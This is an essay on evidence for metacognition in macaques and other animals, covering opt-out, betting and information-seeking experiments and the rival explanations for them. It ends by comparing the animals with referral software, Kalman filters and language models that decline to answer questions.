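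*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a memory task in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find the one familiar picture among nine. The monkey chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones. In a second experiment, the monkeys learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

The immediate transfer shows that the bets did not depend on learned reactions to particular stimuli, but it does not rule out a learned reaction to answering slowly. Hampton points out that the monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet less after slow ones. A rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" would work on any task. Subias and colleagues cite evidence against this explanation from a later experiment, in which monkeys used their response times to judge their answers only when researchers disrupted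 part of the prefrontal cortex.

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010) tested monkeys and people on new tasks, giving them rewards and penalties only after each block of trials and in a different order from the responses that had earned them. Both species still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, answered that simple reinforcement learning can explain animals' responses to uncertainty. In principle, a learner could manage without trial-by-trial feedback by crediting each block's result to every response in it. Blocks with more hard trials end with fewer rewards, so the tendency to answer hard trials would slowly weaken. Learning this way should take many blocks, so how quickly animals start declining is better evidence of metacognition than the fact that they decline.

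### Being unsure and finding the trial hard

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan points out that even immediate transfer is compatible with Perner's suggestion that the animal is only judging the trial to be hard. He does not think the rule against environmental cues settles the matter. If difficulty is an environmental cue, no existing experiment has excluded it. If it isn't, someone has to explain why it differs from the heat of a room.

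Proust's model of metacognition has one mechanism that gathers evidence for each answer and a second that uses past successes and failures to adjust how much confidence an answer requires. Langland-Hassan replies that we could equally describe this same second mechanism as setting how difficult a question may be before the animal stops answering.

The difficulty reading is easier to accept for Natua than for Hampton's monkeys. Natua heard a tone and may have found it hard to classify. The monkeys chose before they saw the test, so if they judged that it would be hard, the judgement must have come from the state of their memory. Perner can still say that they judged the coming test and not their memory, but the two readings then differ only in how the animal represents what it has detected.

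Carruthers explains opting out without a judgement about difficulty. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, so a monkey with only a weak belief about the right answer expects little from the test and is more attracted to the certain reward. When two plans are nearly equal in strength, another mechanism delays the response and prompts the animal to search for information. Subias and colleagues also report a proposal by Carruthers and David Williams that the animal reacts to a perceived risk or to anxiety without being aware of its own ignorance. But a mechanism that compares the strength of two plans and delays the response would count as metacognition for Shea and colleagues, who require only that a process use information about another process. Carruthers's account therefore does more to defend the strong form of metarepresentation than to rule out the weak one.

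*Monkey sees monkey knows*, from the University of Rochester, describes an experiment in which monkeys bet on their answers. A high bet gained three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet gained one token either way. A high bet therefore earned more on average only if the chance of being right was above two thirds. Monkeys bet high more often when the pictures had stronger contrast, although contrast did not affect how often they were right. This fits the reading that the animals may be relying on how difficult a trial looks, since pictures with stronger contrast were easier to see. However, people make the same kind of mistake, and we do not conclude that they lack metacognition.

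Young children are a useful comparison. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes a study in which three-year-olds skipped trials adaptively on a visual task, but how well they did this did not correlate with their results on tests of whether they understood false beliefs. If declining well depended on a concept of belief, we would expect the two to correlate.

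Langland-Hassan suggests that difficulty judgements matter even if they are only about the trial. A person can learn to believe that they do not know the answer when a question is very difficult. An animal that judges difficulty by engaging with the question can already do the first step, and lacks only the concept of knowledge needed for the second. On this view, the opt-out experiments study a component of self-knowledge, even if the animal has no self-knowledge.

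### First attempts and changing odds

*Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports an experiment in which 120 monkeys each made a single choice, so training cannot explain what they did. Each monkey watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes, and could check both hiding places from a spot in the centre. Scientific American reported that 27 of 30 monkeys looked in the centre first when a screen had hidden the food's location, compared with 13 when they had seen where the food went.

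Response competition is still possible here, because a monkey that knows where the food is may go straight to it. If so, a more attractive reward should make animals grab sooner and look less. Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques did not show this pattern in similar experiments. When researchers made looking more effortful, apes and macaques looked less when they already knew the answer but kept looking when they did not. Capuchin monkeys looked less in both cases. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025), capuchins searched more when information was missing but did not adapt their search to which information was missing.

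Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, asked whether macaques could weigh their own chance of success against external odds. A monkey chose between two clouds of moving dots, then judged which way the chosen cloud was moving. In one cloud the direction was obvious, and the number of dots showed the probability that a right answer would be rewarded, from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, a right answer was always rewarded, but only 3 to 75 per cent of the dots moved together. A monkey that expected to be right 80 per cent of the time on the second cloud should prefer it to a reward probability of 0.6 but not 0.9. The researchers rotated the dots by 90 degrees between the choice and the judgement so that the monkeys could not work out the answer in advance.

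All four monkeys chose the second cloud more often when it was the better option, but only on the easier trials. One of them was no more inclined to choose it when its dots moved together more clearly. An ordinary opt-out needs only a fixed cut-off, because the certain reward stays the same. Here the monkeys had to compare their prospects with an alternative that varied. But the difficulty was visible in the dots, so a monkey could have learned how often each degree of scatter led to a reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the monkeys compared options on a common scale than that they monitored themselves.

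### The animals on the four tests

The table applies the same tests to Natua, to the macaques in all these experiments taken together, and to the estimator with a reject option that refers uncertain retinal images to a doctor.

| Criterion | Natua | Macaques | Referral software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Disputed | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Disputed | Pass | Fail |
| Transfer, weak | Disputed | Pass | Pass |
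| Transfer, strong | Disputed | Disputed | Fail |
| Metarepresentation, weak | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Metarepresentation, strong | Disputed | Disputed | Fail |
| Behavioural control, weak | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Behavioural control, strong | Disputed | Pass | Pass |

Researchers dispute most of the dolphin Natua's results because his experiment had one task, one range of tones and three paddles available at once. If response competition explains his choices, he never declined because of an estimate of his own uncertainty. The macaques pass the strong test of flexibility because they look for information, bet and decline, and adjust how much they look to the effort it takes.

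These animals do not clearly pass the strong test of transfer. Their confidence stayed informative when the task changed, and *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) found that four monkeys' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones on both a memory task and a perceptual task. But this does not establish that confidence is on the same scale across tasks. Subias and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys' judgements are more consistent within a type of task than across types, which suggests separate scales.

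The memory experiments make a strong case that macaques have the weak form of metarepresentation, because their choices followed the state of a memory with nothing relevant in view. Hampton (2009) tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation, and Hampton (2019) wrote that some of monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The verdict is still disputed, however, because Perner's reading remains possible. There is no direct evidence for or against the strong form in macaques, and Langland-Hassan knew of no nonverbal test for whether a creature represents its states as its own.

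### The monkey and the machine

The referral software and Hampton's monkeys both decline cases on which they are likely to be wrong, and are more accurate on the rest. In both, declining also depends on something that answering does not. Smith and colleagues describe macaques that had to hold something in memory while judging dot densities. The extra load disrupted their "uncertain" responses but not their "sparse" and "dense" responses, which the researchers take as a sign of higher-level decision-making. Switching off the referral software would likewise leave the network's diagnoses unchanged, so this kind of separation is not enough to show that the part that declines is sophisticated.

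Some findings about the monkeys have no counterpart in the software. The macaques of Kornell and colleagues immediately transferred their betting from perception to memory tasks. The software handles a single disease and would need new training and a new threshold for another. The lack of trial-by-trial feedback is a subtler difference, because the software gets no feedback in use either. But people chose its threshold, and a conformal predictor needs the right answer for each of its calibration cases, while the monkeys that received only block summaries had to work out for themselves which trials to decline.

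A Kalman filter is the best comparison for the decisions the monkeys made from memory. Its variance grows while no readings arrive, so a program that refused to report a position above a set variance would decline after long gaps, like the monkeys. It would also decline if it had never received a reading, as they did when there was no picture to remember. But the filter has the same variance after every five-minute gap. The monkeys accepted some tests after long delays and answered those accurately, so they were responding to how well they remembered on that occasion.

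Language models that abstain from factual questions resemble the monkeys more than any of these systems do, because they can decline questions on many subjects without feedback and answer from what they have stored. But when Ackerman controlled for how difficult a question would look to anyone, the link between a model's knowledge and its decision to answer was weak. Hampton removed the test pictures for the same purpose, and the monkeys did better under that control than the models did under Ackerman's, though on a much simpler task.
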